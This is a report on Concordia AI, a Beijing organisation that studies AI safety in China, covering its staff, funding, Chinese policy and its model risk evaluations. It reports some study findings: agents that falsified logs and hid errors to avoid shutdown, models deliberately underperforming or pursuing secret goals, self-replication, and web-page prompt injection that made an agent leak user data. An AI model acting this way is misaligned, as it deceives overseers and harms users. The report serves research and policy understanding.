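# Concordia AI and its reports on AI safety in China

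## What is Concordia AI, and who runs and funds it?

Concordia AI (安远AI) is an organisation in Beijing that works on the safety and governance of advanced artificial intelligence. Its staff write about what Chinese researchers, companies and officials are doing to reduce the risks of AI. They also test AI models for dangerous abilities, help set Chinese safety standards, and arrange meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. Brian Tse founded it and is its chief executive.

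Tse divided this work into three parts in *Chinese AI*, an October 2025 interview with the American podcaster Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution. First, Concordia takes part in national committees that set AI standards, and it advises government bodies. Second, it helps AI companies and laboratories develop and follow safety frameworks. Third, it holds forums in China and Singapore, attends United Nations meetings and the global AI summits, and publishes research explaining AI governance in the region to foreigners. Labenz wondered whether FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation that also supports international meetings, was the closest equivalent. Tse saw a lot of common ground, but said that Concordia was also involved in national policy and standard-setting, and he could not say whether other groups were.

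Most of this concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A system that counted as frontier AI two years ago may now be ordinary. Specialists worry about these models for two different reasons. One is misuse risk, the risk that people might use a model to cause serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. The model is then doing what its user wants, and a developer can respond by training it to refuse, or by watching for suspicious users and cutting them off. The other is loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and training a model to refuse every question about nerve agents may not reduce the risk.

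Loss of control is easier to picture now that companies sell AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Labenz spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and reported in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that agents were the safety topic he heard about everywhere. People usually gave the same reason, that AI had gone from answering questions to taking actions.

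Chinese developers also release many of their strongest models as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor users and withdraw the model if necessary. Once the weights are released, anyone with a copy can run the model without that monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Labenz came across a disagreement about how much this matters. American safety researchers tend to ask what the most malicious users could do with the weights. Chinese regulation applies to the service a company offers, partly on the assumption that very few people could run such a large model themselves.

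Concordia's *State of AI Safety in China* reports and its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, cover Chinese research and policy for readers abroad. The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the Framework) is a guide for developers on managing severe risks. Concordia wrote it with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and published it in July 2025. Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform (the Risk Monitor) scores models from many Chinese and foreign developers on capability and safety. Concordia also runs forums at the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main annual AI conference, held in Shanghai each July with government backing. It also takes part in Track 2 dialogues, which are talks between experts from different countries who do not officially represent their governments.

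### Founding, name and legal form

Concordia's founding is usually dated to about 2020. Tse's account is consistent with that, though he did not name a year. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he consulted for OpenAI around 2019, went back to Beijing, did some work with the Beijing Academy of AI (a state-backed laboratory), and founded Concordia "around that time".

Concordia AI was formerly called Concordia Consulting. The old name still appears in GovAI's *Brian Tse*, an undated profile from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at the University of Oxford. The current name appears in SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2023), a contributor's biography that the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) posted on 4 December 2023, so the name had changed by then.

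Tse and his colleagues call Concordia a "social enterprise", and he introduced it that way at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to Concordia AI's own transcript. The phrase generally means an organisation that earns at least some of its income by trading for a social purpose. Chinese national law has no separate category for social enterprises, so an organisation that uses the label may be an ordinary company or a registered nonprofit. A company has owners and can sell its services to anyone, while a Chinese nonprofit needs official approval and works within a narrower scope. The old name and the word "startup" in the Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse*, another short profile, both suggest a company, but neither is conclusive. A brief search found no statement of Concordia's legal form, but it did not cover the Chinese company registers, which may well contain the answer.

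### The people

Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety, and he has studied at Harvard, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong. He says he started in AI about ten years before the 2025 interview, when he was at Tsinghua and a company that made hardware for deep learning. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, got him interested in governance. He moved to Britain and became a policy affiliate of GovAI, where he studied how governments had handled earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. He presented his work at DeepMind in London.

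In the same period, he was a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, an American nonprofit that large technology companies set up to develop good practice in the field. He also advised OpenAI, as an outsider, on the social effects of early language models such as GPT-2 and on how to release them. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for months in 2019 over fears of misuse. He wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, and, according to GovAI, advised several writers of books or papers on AI about publishing in China. He also helped the Beijing Academy of AI draw up one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, and co-edited *Global Perspective on AI Governance* for Tongji University Press.

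Tse kept his foreign connection after founding Concordia. SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025) still listed him as a GovAI policy affiliate in April 2025. That entry repeats the one from December 2023 almost word for word, which suggests that Tse supplied the text. Short biographies like this are good evidence of how he presents his career, but weaker evidence of how much he did in each post.

Kwan Yee Ng is the other staff member with a detailed public record. AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*, a profile from an AI governance programme at Oxford that seems to date from about 2024, gives her title as senior program manager, though this may have changed since. She handled Concordia's dealings with the United Nations, the global AI summits and the Track 2 dialogues, and published research on AI safety in China. While at Concordia, she also helped write the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced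 AI*, the main international review of evidence in the field, which 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union supported. Before Concordia she worked with Wang Jisi, a professor at Peking University's Institute for International and Strategic Studies, and before that she was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term survival and has since closed.

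Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad appear to write most regular issues of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, based on its bylines, which don't give job titles. They also wrote the 2026 *State of AI Safety in China* report with Ng and Tse.

A brief search found no total for Concordia AI's staff. Its main office is in Beijing. *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity*, a job notice from autumn 2025, offered US$76,000 to US$108,000 a year to someone who would spend at least 70% of the year in that office. The notice appeared on a website of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Concordia AI also has some kind of base in Singapore. In an undated advertisement, *Research Manager/Researcher, International AI Governance*, it mentioned its "growing presence" there and its collaboration with the AI Verify Foundation, a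 Singaporean body for AI testing. It wanted the new recruit to be in Singapore for at least half the year.

### Money and ties to government

Salaries like that, and staff in more than one country, imply a steady income. A brief search for its source found no financial accounts and no lists of donors or paying clients. The search did not cover Concordia's own website or the databases in which foundations record their grants, so it does not show that Concordia keeps its funding secret.

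Consulting probably provides some of Concordia's income. The word was in its old name, the 2025 job notice listed consulting among the duties, and consultants normally charge for work like helping companies build safety frameworks. But the search found no information on whether the laboratories and companies Concordia helps pay for that help, or how much. It is therefore unclear whether any of the developers whose models Concordia tests are also its customers.

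Tse calls Concordia independent, and outsiders have repeated the word. Wendell Wallach, host of the Carnegie Council podcast episode *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), introduced it as an "independent Beijing-based organization". The search turned up no evidence of state ownership or control. But Concordia works closely with official bodies through the standards committees, its advice to government and its joint authorship with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Tse told Labenz that technology and policy circles in Chinese cities are "quite intertwined", much more so than Silicon Valley and Washington.

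Concordia is therefore independent in a looser sense than an American campaign group would be. It needs the goodwill of officials and state laboratories for much of its work, but it can publish unwelcome results. The Risk Monitor gives Chinese models lower safety scores than those of the leading American companies, and as The Cognitive Revolution pointed out in the notes to Labenz's account, Concordia publishes these scores from China, in both Chinese and English, without apparent difficulty.

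### Why such an organisation is rare in China

In the United States, AI safety developed largely in nonprofits. A few people with a fringe idea needed to persuade only one wealthy patron, and no official had to approve the idea first. Labenz thinks China never had the conditions for this. He reported that people can set up nonprofits there, but the approval process is more burdensome, the range of accepted work is much narrower, and political activism is ruled out. Most Chinese nonprofits provide a service that everyone already agrees is useful, and donors are similarly cautious.

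So the work went to the universities, and to a lesser extent the companies. Labenz believes Chinese academics took up AI safety faster than American academics but more slowly than American nonprofits. He also thinks this made the field less speculative, because professors who have followed a conventional career are less inclined to speculate about unlikely catastrophes. When he asked one professor who had published a lot on AI safety whether colleagues swapped estimates of the probability of doom over lunch, the man was surprised that Americans did. Labenz formed these impressions as a visitor, in conversations with people he agreed not to name, and he admits he has no firm explanation for why Chinese universities moved faster than American ones.

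EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that 20 of the 28 key research groups in Concordia's July 2026 report are at universities, and that Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to about one paper in ten. Concordia made the count itself and covered groups that publish research, so it could miss small organisations that do other things. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025, and its backers present it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its founding members include universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

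Money is the more contested part of the explanation. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, summarised by EconoTimes, the writer Nick Corvino argued that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Nobody has measured this. The nearest statistics come from an annual survey of Chinese giving, which put donations to social organisations and Red Cross bodies at 151 billion yuan in 2023. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan, but the survey does not separate out AI safety. Companies gave about three-quarters of the total, but individuals still gave 33.9 billion yuan, so a lack of private wealth cannot be the whole explanation. Labenz's point about which causes donors regard as respectable seems at least as important.

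Under China's Overseas NGO Law, a foreign nonprofit may finance activities in China only if it registers a representative office or files each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. Funds for a temporary activity must pass through the partner's bank account. For domestic charities, a 2023 amendment added to Article 4 of the Charity Law the principle that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. One person told Labenz that some people in China see AI safety as a Western operation to slow the country down, but Labenz met nobody who seemed to believe this.

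A safety group outside the universities and state laboratories can try to support itself with fees instead, but then, as Corvino pointed out, it has to find customers willing to pay for safety. Concordia has the same problem if consulting provides part of its income.

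## What do its reports and newsletter say about AI safety in China?

The fourth edition of *State of AI Safety in China* covers July 2025 to June 2026. Concordia AI released it on 14 July 2026, along with an interactive companion website. The report surveys Chinese rules on AI, China's positions in international talks, technical research, company practice and what Chinese experts think about the risks. Across the series, Concordia argues that Chinese concern about frontier AI is real and growing.

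Concordia counted 57 papers on frontier AI safety by Chinese researchers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, EconoTimes reported. It also counted 28 key research groups, up from 11 in its May 2024 edition. Both increases are probably real, but Concordia's way of counting makes them harder to interpret than they look.

Wagner and Lindblad covered the same twelve months in the newsletter as events happened, and its issues give a good idea of what Chinese institutions did.

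### Rules and warnings in 2025–26

Chinese officials worried a lot about AI agents in 2026. An agent called OpenClaw became a craze there early that year, and in mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak its user's data. A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" (OpenClaw's mascot is a lobster). The topic passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

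Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the spring issue of its newsletter, covers two sets of binding rules. On 10 April, five agencies issued final rules on AI companions that forbid companies from offering virtual partners or family members to minors and require parental consent for users under 14. The agencies softened a draft requirement that a person take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. Companies must instead take "necessary intervention measures" and call a guardian or emergency contact. The other set of rules requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they start, which the draft had required only "where conditions permit".

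China still has no general AI law. A group at Nanjing University became the third set of scholars to propose one. Its draft is 13 pages long, while the other two are about 30 pages each. The same month, two articles in state media argued against legislating soon, on the grounds that a general law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. The legislature did add AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* pointed out that the revision created no new obligations.

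Some of what Concordia reported counts against its own argument, so its newsletter probably doesn't exist to make China look good. One of the main items in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* is a long report in which a state-affiliated think tank accepts loss of control as a risk but gives it medium-to-low priority, because it thinks this is unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. An official white paper on arms control warned about AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses, but did not address biological, nuclear or cyber misuse.

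### What has changed since 2023

The first edition came out in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Tse shared it with other attendees. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that for most of the previous five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the fear of catastrophic risks at all, but that by August 2024 there was "mounting evidence" that they did.

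Concordia had published some of that evidence in the May 2024 edition, a deck of 107 slides. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for more research on frontier AI safety, and had joined more than 120 countries in sponsoring a United Nations resolution on AI. Chinese teams had previously tested models mainly for toxic language, bias and forbidden content. By then, a Shanghai AI Laboratory benchmark, SALAD-Bench, had over 200 questions on categories such as biological and chemical harms and cyberattacks, and a team at Tianjin University was testing models for power-seeking. Few researchers were trying to explain the internal workings of frontier models, partly because much of that work used smaller models.

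The 2024 edition was less encouraging about industry and local government. Several influential industry associations had set up safety projects, but these dealt mainly with content and data security. The three main AI hubs, including Beijing and Shanghai, had large-model policies meant mainly to speed up development.

In July 2024 the third plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's leadership that sets the party's strategic direction, proposed oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Official study materials, which Xi Jinping helped edit, put AI safety in the same class as biosecurity and natural disasters. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on the 2024 edition, Ng called this one of the strongest public signals so far that the top leadership was concerned. In 2025 the newsletter covered AI safety in national security planning.

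TC260, the committee that writes many of China's AI standards, has gone furthest in addressing frontier risks in official documents. It published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 (a different document from the Framework that Concordia co-wrote), a second version in 2025 and a third in September 2026. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found more concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control in the second version, which is not binding. Over three years, official documents have become much more explicit about frontier risks, but the binding rules that Concordia describes still deal mostly with content, data, children and research ethics.

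### How Concordia counts papers

Concordia set out its method in the May 2024 edition. To enter the database, a paper or preprint must be relevant to frontier AI safety, study a frontier model, and have a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors. Concordia mainly counts large general-purpose models as frontier models, along with some AI models for scientific research. It accepted that this would exclude many relevant papers on smaller models because it wanted a clearly defined dataset. It sorts the papers by subject: alignment (roughly, giving a model the right goals), robustness to attack, wider social risks such as deepfakes, and several kinds of monitoring.

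The slides don't define "substantial contribution" and refer readers to a guide inside the database. But the list of research groups suggests that Concordia interprets "Chinese" broadly. One group is at Microsoft Research Asia, part of an American company. Another is at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but the people who did its safety research were in the United States.

The spring 2026 newsletter describes a paper that would qualify under these rules, *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the phone company China Mobile gave agents tasks that they could finish only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten frontier models tested had misalignment rates above 65%. When an agent had reason to think it might be shut down, it would falsify logs and hide errors to keep running. Concordia would probably file the paper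 under evaluations.

If the same team had studied how stickers on a road sign fool a small image-recognition program, Concordia would leave the paper out because the program is not a frontier model, even though the work would matter to people in self-driving cars. Concordia also excludes work on preventing the theft of a frontier model's weights, which it classes as security, and work on autonomous weapons.

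In 2024 Concordia reported an average of 6 papers a month over seven months of 2023, then nearly 15 a month over the next six. The figures of 36 and 57, however, are for single months. Researchers tend to post papers in bursts around conference deadlines, so comparing two single months could exaggerate the growth or hide part of it.

The figures would also mislead if Concordia had changed its criteria, and EconoTimes did not report whether it had. In the spring of 2026, Concordia AI put the database at over 700 papers for April 2023 to November 2025. The 2024 averages account for about 130 of these, which leaves at least 570 for the following 19 months. If output had risen steadily from 15 papers a month in April 2024 to 36 in June 2025, and then towards 57 in April 2026, those 19 months would have produced about 580. The two totals are close, so Concordia probably did not loosen its criteria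 abruptly for the 2026 edition. However, the total would look much the same if it had loosened them gradually from 2024 onwards.

The number of research groups is a weaker measure. For the 2024 edition, Concordia took the last two or three names on each paper, because senior researchers who guide the work are usually listed last. It counted a group as "key" if at least one such person had appeared on three or more papers. This test was stricter than the one in 2023, and the list shrank from 13 groups to 11 even though research was growing. If Concordia kept the three-paper threshold, more groups would meet it simply because everyone was publishing more, so some of the rise from 11 to 28 would count the growth in papers a second time.

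The counts also don't measure quality. In 2024 Concordia tried to assess it by checking whether the senior researchers had won best-paper awards or nominations at top conferences, or ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. At least one had in 8 of the 11 groups. Concordia admitted that these measures were incomplete and out of date. A bigger problem is that a professor can earn both honours without writing a good paper on safety. It is also hard to tell from the counts or these measures whether a company has changed a model because of a paper.

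China leads the United States in AI papers and citations, according to Stanford's AI Index as quoted in South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). Tsinghua University researchers were lead authors on 174 papers at one international conference. By comparison, 57 safety papers in a month from the whole country is not many. To show that safety is taking up a larger share of Chinese AI research, Concordia would need to divide its count by the total number of AI papers, which has also been rising.

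### The newsletter

*AI Safety in China* has kept an irregular schedule. Concordia AI advertised an issue every two weeks, according to the tagline recorded by the newsletter directory Reletter, but covered January to March 2025 in one long issue. It explained that its staff had been busy with the AI summit in France and hoped to return to publishing monthly. Between 10 September and 29 October 2026, it published four issues.

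Earlier issues of the newsletter had only a number for a title and tried to cover everything. Concordia now publishes numbered "briefs", each with a headline about the main story, and longer analyses of a single subject. On 30 September 2026, for instance, Wagner published an essay on whether it is safe for China to release its best models with open weights.

A typical news item has three parts. "Background" covers what happened and who was responsible, "Content" summarises the document, often with article numbers, and "Implications" gives Concordia's opinion. In the spring 2026 item on agents, for example, the background is that TC260, which had recently set up a working group on AI safety, had published a 90-page report on agents. According to the "Content" section, the report examines four things an agent does (perceiving, planning, remembering and acting) and identifies 11 threats, mostly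 near-term ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. TC260 also proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. Under "Implications", Concordia concludes that Chinese authorities are moving from one-off warnings about OpenClaw to a more systematic approach.

This is useful because it condenses a 90-page Chinese document into three paragraphs and shows the reader roughly where the summary stops and the opinion starts. Some opinion still appears in the "Content" part, where Concordia remarks that measures to limit an agent's autonomy suggest "some concern about loss of human control". That may be right, but a company would want the same limits on an unreliable agent that kept deleting files. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025) similarly interprets an official's use of the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" as a sign of worry about AI escaping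 control, though "controllable" could just as well mean that the government can control the technology.

In the same spring issue, Concordia announced that TC260 had admitted it to its AI safety working group, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia therefore reports on a committee it belongs to, and the chairman's laboratory is its co-author. Membership presumably helps it understand the committee, but readers should expect it to be polite about TC260.

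### What "safety" means in Chinese policy

The ambiguity of "controllable" is part of a larger translation problem. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of a leak of personal data, a chatbot that helps someone make a nerve agent, or a chatbot that gives a politically unacceptable answer about the Communist Party. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects to optimistic accounts of Chinese policy mainly on the grounds that the official idea of safe AI includes political control, and so differs fundamentally from what foreigners usually mean.

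The standards provide good evidence for this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a Chinese standard for generative AI that names more than 30 safety risks. These include risks that would be familiar anywhere, such as biased algorithms and copyright infringement, as well as risks in how a model answers questions about China's political system and history. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites newer research that found political requirements have become more common in such standards.

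But the standard that CSET translated appears to be the one TC260 issued in February 2024, and Ng found that it also advises companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help with biological weapons. It has no concrete tests for these risks, and the first draft of the national standard meant to replace it did not mention them. Still, the 2024 standard deals with both censorship and self-replicating AI, and TC260 evidently saw no need to separate the two. Critics are right that political control is part of official "safety", but that doesn't mean the rest is a pretence.

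Concordia deals with this ambiguity mostly by defining its terms. In 2024 it told readers that the Chinese term covers both safety and security, limited its survey to frontier risks, and promised to write "AI safety/security" where the original was ambiguous. That is fair to a careful reader, but it also means that the survey collects the parts of Chinese policy that foreign safety researchers would recognise without showing how much of the whole they make up. Someone who read only Concordia's summaries could easily overestimate their share.

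Ng came closer to answering the critics. She accepted that regulation had so far concentrated on social stability and data security, but argued that regulators could use the same tools for frontier risks. Companies must already assess their models for safety and then enter them in a government registry. If officials became worried about biological weapons, they could add that risk to the assessment. Most countries had nothing similar in 2024, so this is an advantage, but it is unclear whether Chinese officials will use the system for frontier risks.

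### How seriously does China take it?

The answer depends on who in China is meant. The case is strongest for researchers, even after all the reservations about counting papers.

Officials' views are harder to judge. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) thought that the authorities were still concentrating on the content models produce, and much less on loss of control. The same month, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a new state-led safety test for large models addresses data leaks and invented facts. But Concordia AI's brief of 10 September 2026 led with a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control and the use of AI in biology. Xi also said in Washington that month that AI must stay under human control (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

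Also in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed American proposals to slow down frontier AI as "fearmongering", though President Trump did not want to slow down either. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not accept a pause on terms set by American firms. A government could believe that and still fear losing control of AI, so the ministry's remark doesn't show that China is unworried about that risk.

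Officials' motives are just as hard to determine when they do restrict something. Chinese media have discussed limits on foreign access to the country's open-weight models, and a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* could not tell whether the reason was concern about AI risks or fear of leaking valuable technology. Concordia's reports can show what an official document contains, but they can't establish why officials chose a policy.

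Companies have the weakest record. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only nine of those models had results at or before launch. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes that the companies may have tested other models privately. The count also goes back to 2021, when hardly anyone expected such results, so the rate for recent flagship models could be higher. Even so, it is a poor record for companies that have signed public safety pledges. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the international Seoul commitments by October 2025.

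Some signs of change appeared in the autumn of 2026. Concordia's briefs reported a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and new limits on the Kimi models' help with cyberattacks. In December, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Chinese companies were finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

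## How does it assess the risks of AI models?

Chinese developers publish few safety results, so much of what outsiders know about their models comes from other people's tests. Concordia's Risk Monitor scores models that are already on the market, without needing the developer's help. Its Framework gives developers a procedure for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### The Framework

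The Framework applies ordinary risk management to frontier AI. A developer works out what could go wrong and how, decides how much risk is too much, tests the model, and restricts or stops it if the results are bad. Testing continues after release, because models and the ways people use them change.

The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts the risks into four categories by the source of the threat. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders. Loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control. Accidents happen when an operator makes a mistake or a model misjudges a situation in safety-critical infrastructure. Systemic risks arise when AI spreads faster than laws and institutions can adapt, so there may be no single model to blame. The categories are a little untidy, because loss of control also includes a gradual decline in human oversight,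 which could happen even with an obedient model if people handed too many decisions over to it.

The next step is the E-T-C analysis, named after the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. The developer asks which combinations of the three could lead to serious harm. It sets a red line at an intolerable outcome and, as an early warning, a yellow line at a concrete scenario that could lead to that outcome.

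Cyberattacks are one example, though the details here are illustrative and not the Framework's own wording. The threat source is a criminal gang or a hostile government. The enabling capability is finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The environment matters because a model that can run programs on the internet is more dangerous than the same model answering questions in a chat window. The red line might be an attack that shuts down a city's hospitals, and the yellow line might be a model that could guide an amateur through most of the steps of such an attack.

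The developer then tests the model and places it in a zone. A model in the green zone can go on general release, with continuous monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen the safeguards and control the deployment, perhaps by selling access only to customers it has vetted. In the red zone, the developer must suspend "development and/or deployment" until it has reduced the risk.

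That "and/or" doesn't settle whether a developer must stop developing a model or only hold back its release. Postponing the release may be enough to prevent misuse, since outsiders can't misuse a model they don't have. But a model that could escape human control might do so inside the company, during training or testing. A company also can't control the deployment of an open-weight model, so the yellow zone, read strictly, would often mean keeping the weights private, which would be a big change for many Chinese developers.

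AI45Lab lists the current version as F1.5, but this is an update of the test report, not the guide. There is no sign of a revised guide since July 2025.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first test results the same month as the Framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The laboratory tested them in seven risk areas, which belong to three of the Framework's four categories, but did not test for the fourth, accidents.

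| Risk area | What the laboratory tested | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking exercises, and attacks that the model carries out alone | All models green |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, refusal to share it, and spotting errors in laboratory protocols | Most models possibly yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow |
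| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure, and doing badly in tests on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Seeming to pursue the assigned goal while secretly pursuing another | All models green |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on another machine without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone |

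No model crossed a red line. The laboratory did not assign a zone for collusion because, as a systemic risk, it can't be judged from the model alone. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and it said that firmer claims would need more detailed work on how an attack might happen.

The results for "most models" are less reassuring than they look, because the sample included small and fairly weak ones. Three of the 18 had eight billion parameters or fewer. One of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, scored 6.7% on a hard mathematics contest on which OpenAI's o4-mini scored 86.7%. A model that weak was not a concern for self-replication in the first place. The models in the yellow zone for scheming and self-replication were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This result is more useful, because most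 leading developers were moving towards such models. The laboratory also found that newer models were getting gradually lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, covers the second round, which tested 13 models available by the end of January. Eight were Chinese, as in the first round, but they came from six companies instead of two. DeepSeek was not included this time. The round updated five of the seven areas and left out collusion and, more surprisingly, biology and chemistry, where the earlier result had been the least certain.

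In the hacking exercises, models quickly solved the easy and medium tasks but consistently failed those that needed long planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their own errors. This limit may not have lasted. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every seven months. At that rate, that length would have nearly tripled by December 2026.

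Their result on deception is more worrying for developers. When just 1% to 5% of the examples used in further training were bad, models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too. A company that collects training data from its users could easily include that many bad examples by accident. Reducing their share improved honesty only slightly.

The laboratory also tested remedies in this round, with mixed success. A new training method cut the opinion shifts in its persuasion test by up to 62%, but the test measured models persuading other models, so the effect on people could differ. For agents that build up their own memories and tools as they work, written safety reminders gave only superficial protection. The laboratory also watched OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that mixing with other agents did not seem to make them less safe.

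Unlike the 2025 summary, the summary of version 1.5 doesn't sort the models into zones, so it is hard to say whether they had moved closer to a red line.

Both rounds are credited to Shanghai AI Laboratory. The title page of the 2025 report names only the laboratory, and the report cites Concordia as co-author of the Framework. Some Concordia staff may still have helped, since the report credits individual contributors in a separate section. Version 1.5 lists 21 authors under the laboratory's name, including its head, Zhou Bowen, but not Tse, Ng, Wagner or Lindblad.

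### The Risk Monitor

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its Risk Monitor at WAIC on 19 July 2026. In August it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". The earlier indices came from the previous version of the platform, so the rise may partly reflect the change of version.

The platform gives each model two scores in each risk area, both based on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The capability score measures skills that could help someone cause harm or help a model escape control. The safety score measures things like how often the model refuses harmful requests. The Risk Index combines the two scores, rising with capability and falling with safety.

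A brief search did not find the index's exact formula, but the results suggest that safety affects it heavily. In Concordia's first report, the GPT and Claude families had low indices in every risk area, even though they were among the most capable models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat human experts at planning a type of genetic experiment, and GPT-5 came close to them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. If the index mostly reflected capability, these models would have been near the top.

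Concordia also keeps a list of the models with the worst combinations of capability and safety scores. For example, if one model scores 70 for capability and 50 for safety, and another scores 80 and 40, Concordia leaves the first off the list because the second is both more capable and less safe. In 2025 most of the models on the list were reasoning models. They were far more capable than other models, but their safety scores were about the same.

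That first report covered the third quarter of 2025 and models from 15 developers. Over the previous year, the highest Risk Index had risen by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. Concordia calculated these rises from the worst score that any model had reached so far, which cannot fall even when developers improve their models, as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax all did after early peaks in cyber, biological and chemical risk. The percentages therefore describe the most dangerous model available and are a poor guide to the typical one.

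Most of the evidence in the first report pointed to growing capabilities and weak safeguards. In a year, the best score on a test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks rose from 68.9 to 88.0, and the best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7. Four models beat human experts at finding mistakes in biological protocols. Yet only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of one set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused less than 20% of them. Refusal rates for dangerous chemistry questions had barely improved over the year.

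The findings had changed somewhat by May 2026. Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety on loss of control had stagnated. A jump in the misuse indices two months later is therefore more likely to be due to more capable models, a changed method, or both than to worse safeguards.

The new method probably accounts for a good part of the rise, though some of it is surely real, since capability grew quickly in 2026. Even at 50% a year, the fastest rate in the first report, an index would take nearly three years to triple, so a severalfold rise within months would be a sharp break with the earlier trend. Concordia could measure the new method's effect by scoring the same models under both versions. A brief search found no such comparison, so the 2026 indices shouldn't be put on the same graph as those from 2025.

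### What the scores can miss

Concordia relies on public benchmarks, which makes its work easier to repeat and check. But developers can see the questions too. Some may end up in a model's training data, by accident or otherwise, and make the model look more capable or better behaved than it is. A test on which the best model already scores 91.7 out of 100 also can't measure much further progress, so evaluators have to keep replacing their tests, which makes trends hard to track.

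Refusal rates are a reasonable measure of an open-weight model's safeguards, at least until someone retrains it. They are less suitable for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because a refusal test would hardly reflect the company's filters and monitoring of users. Concordia's first report found that open-weight and proprietary models were generally about equally safe, except in biology, where the open-weight models did notably worse. The real gap in safety is probably wider than these scores suggest, because they don't account for retraining or for most of the effect of company filters and monitoring.

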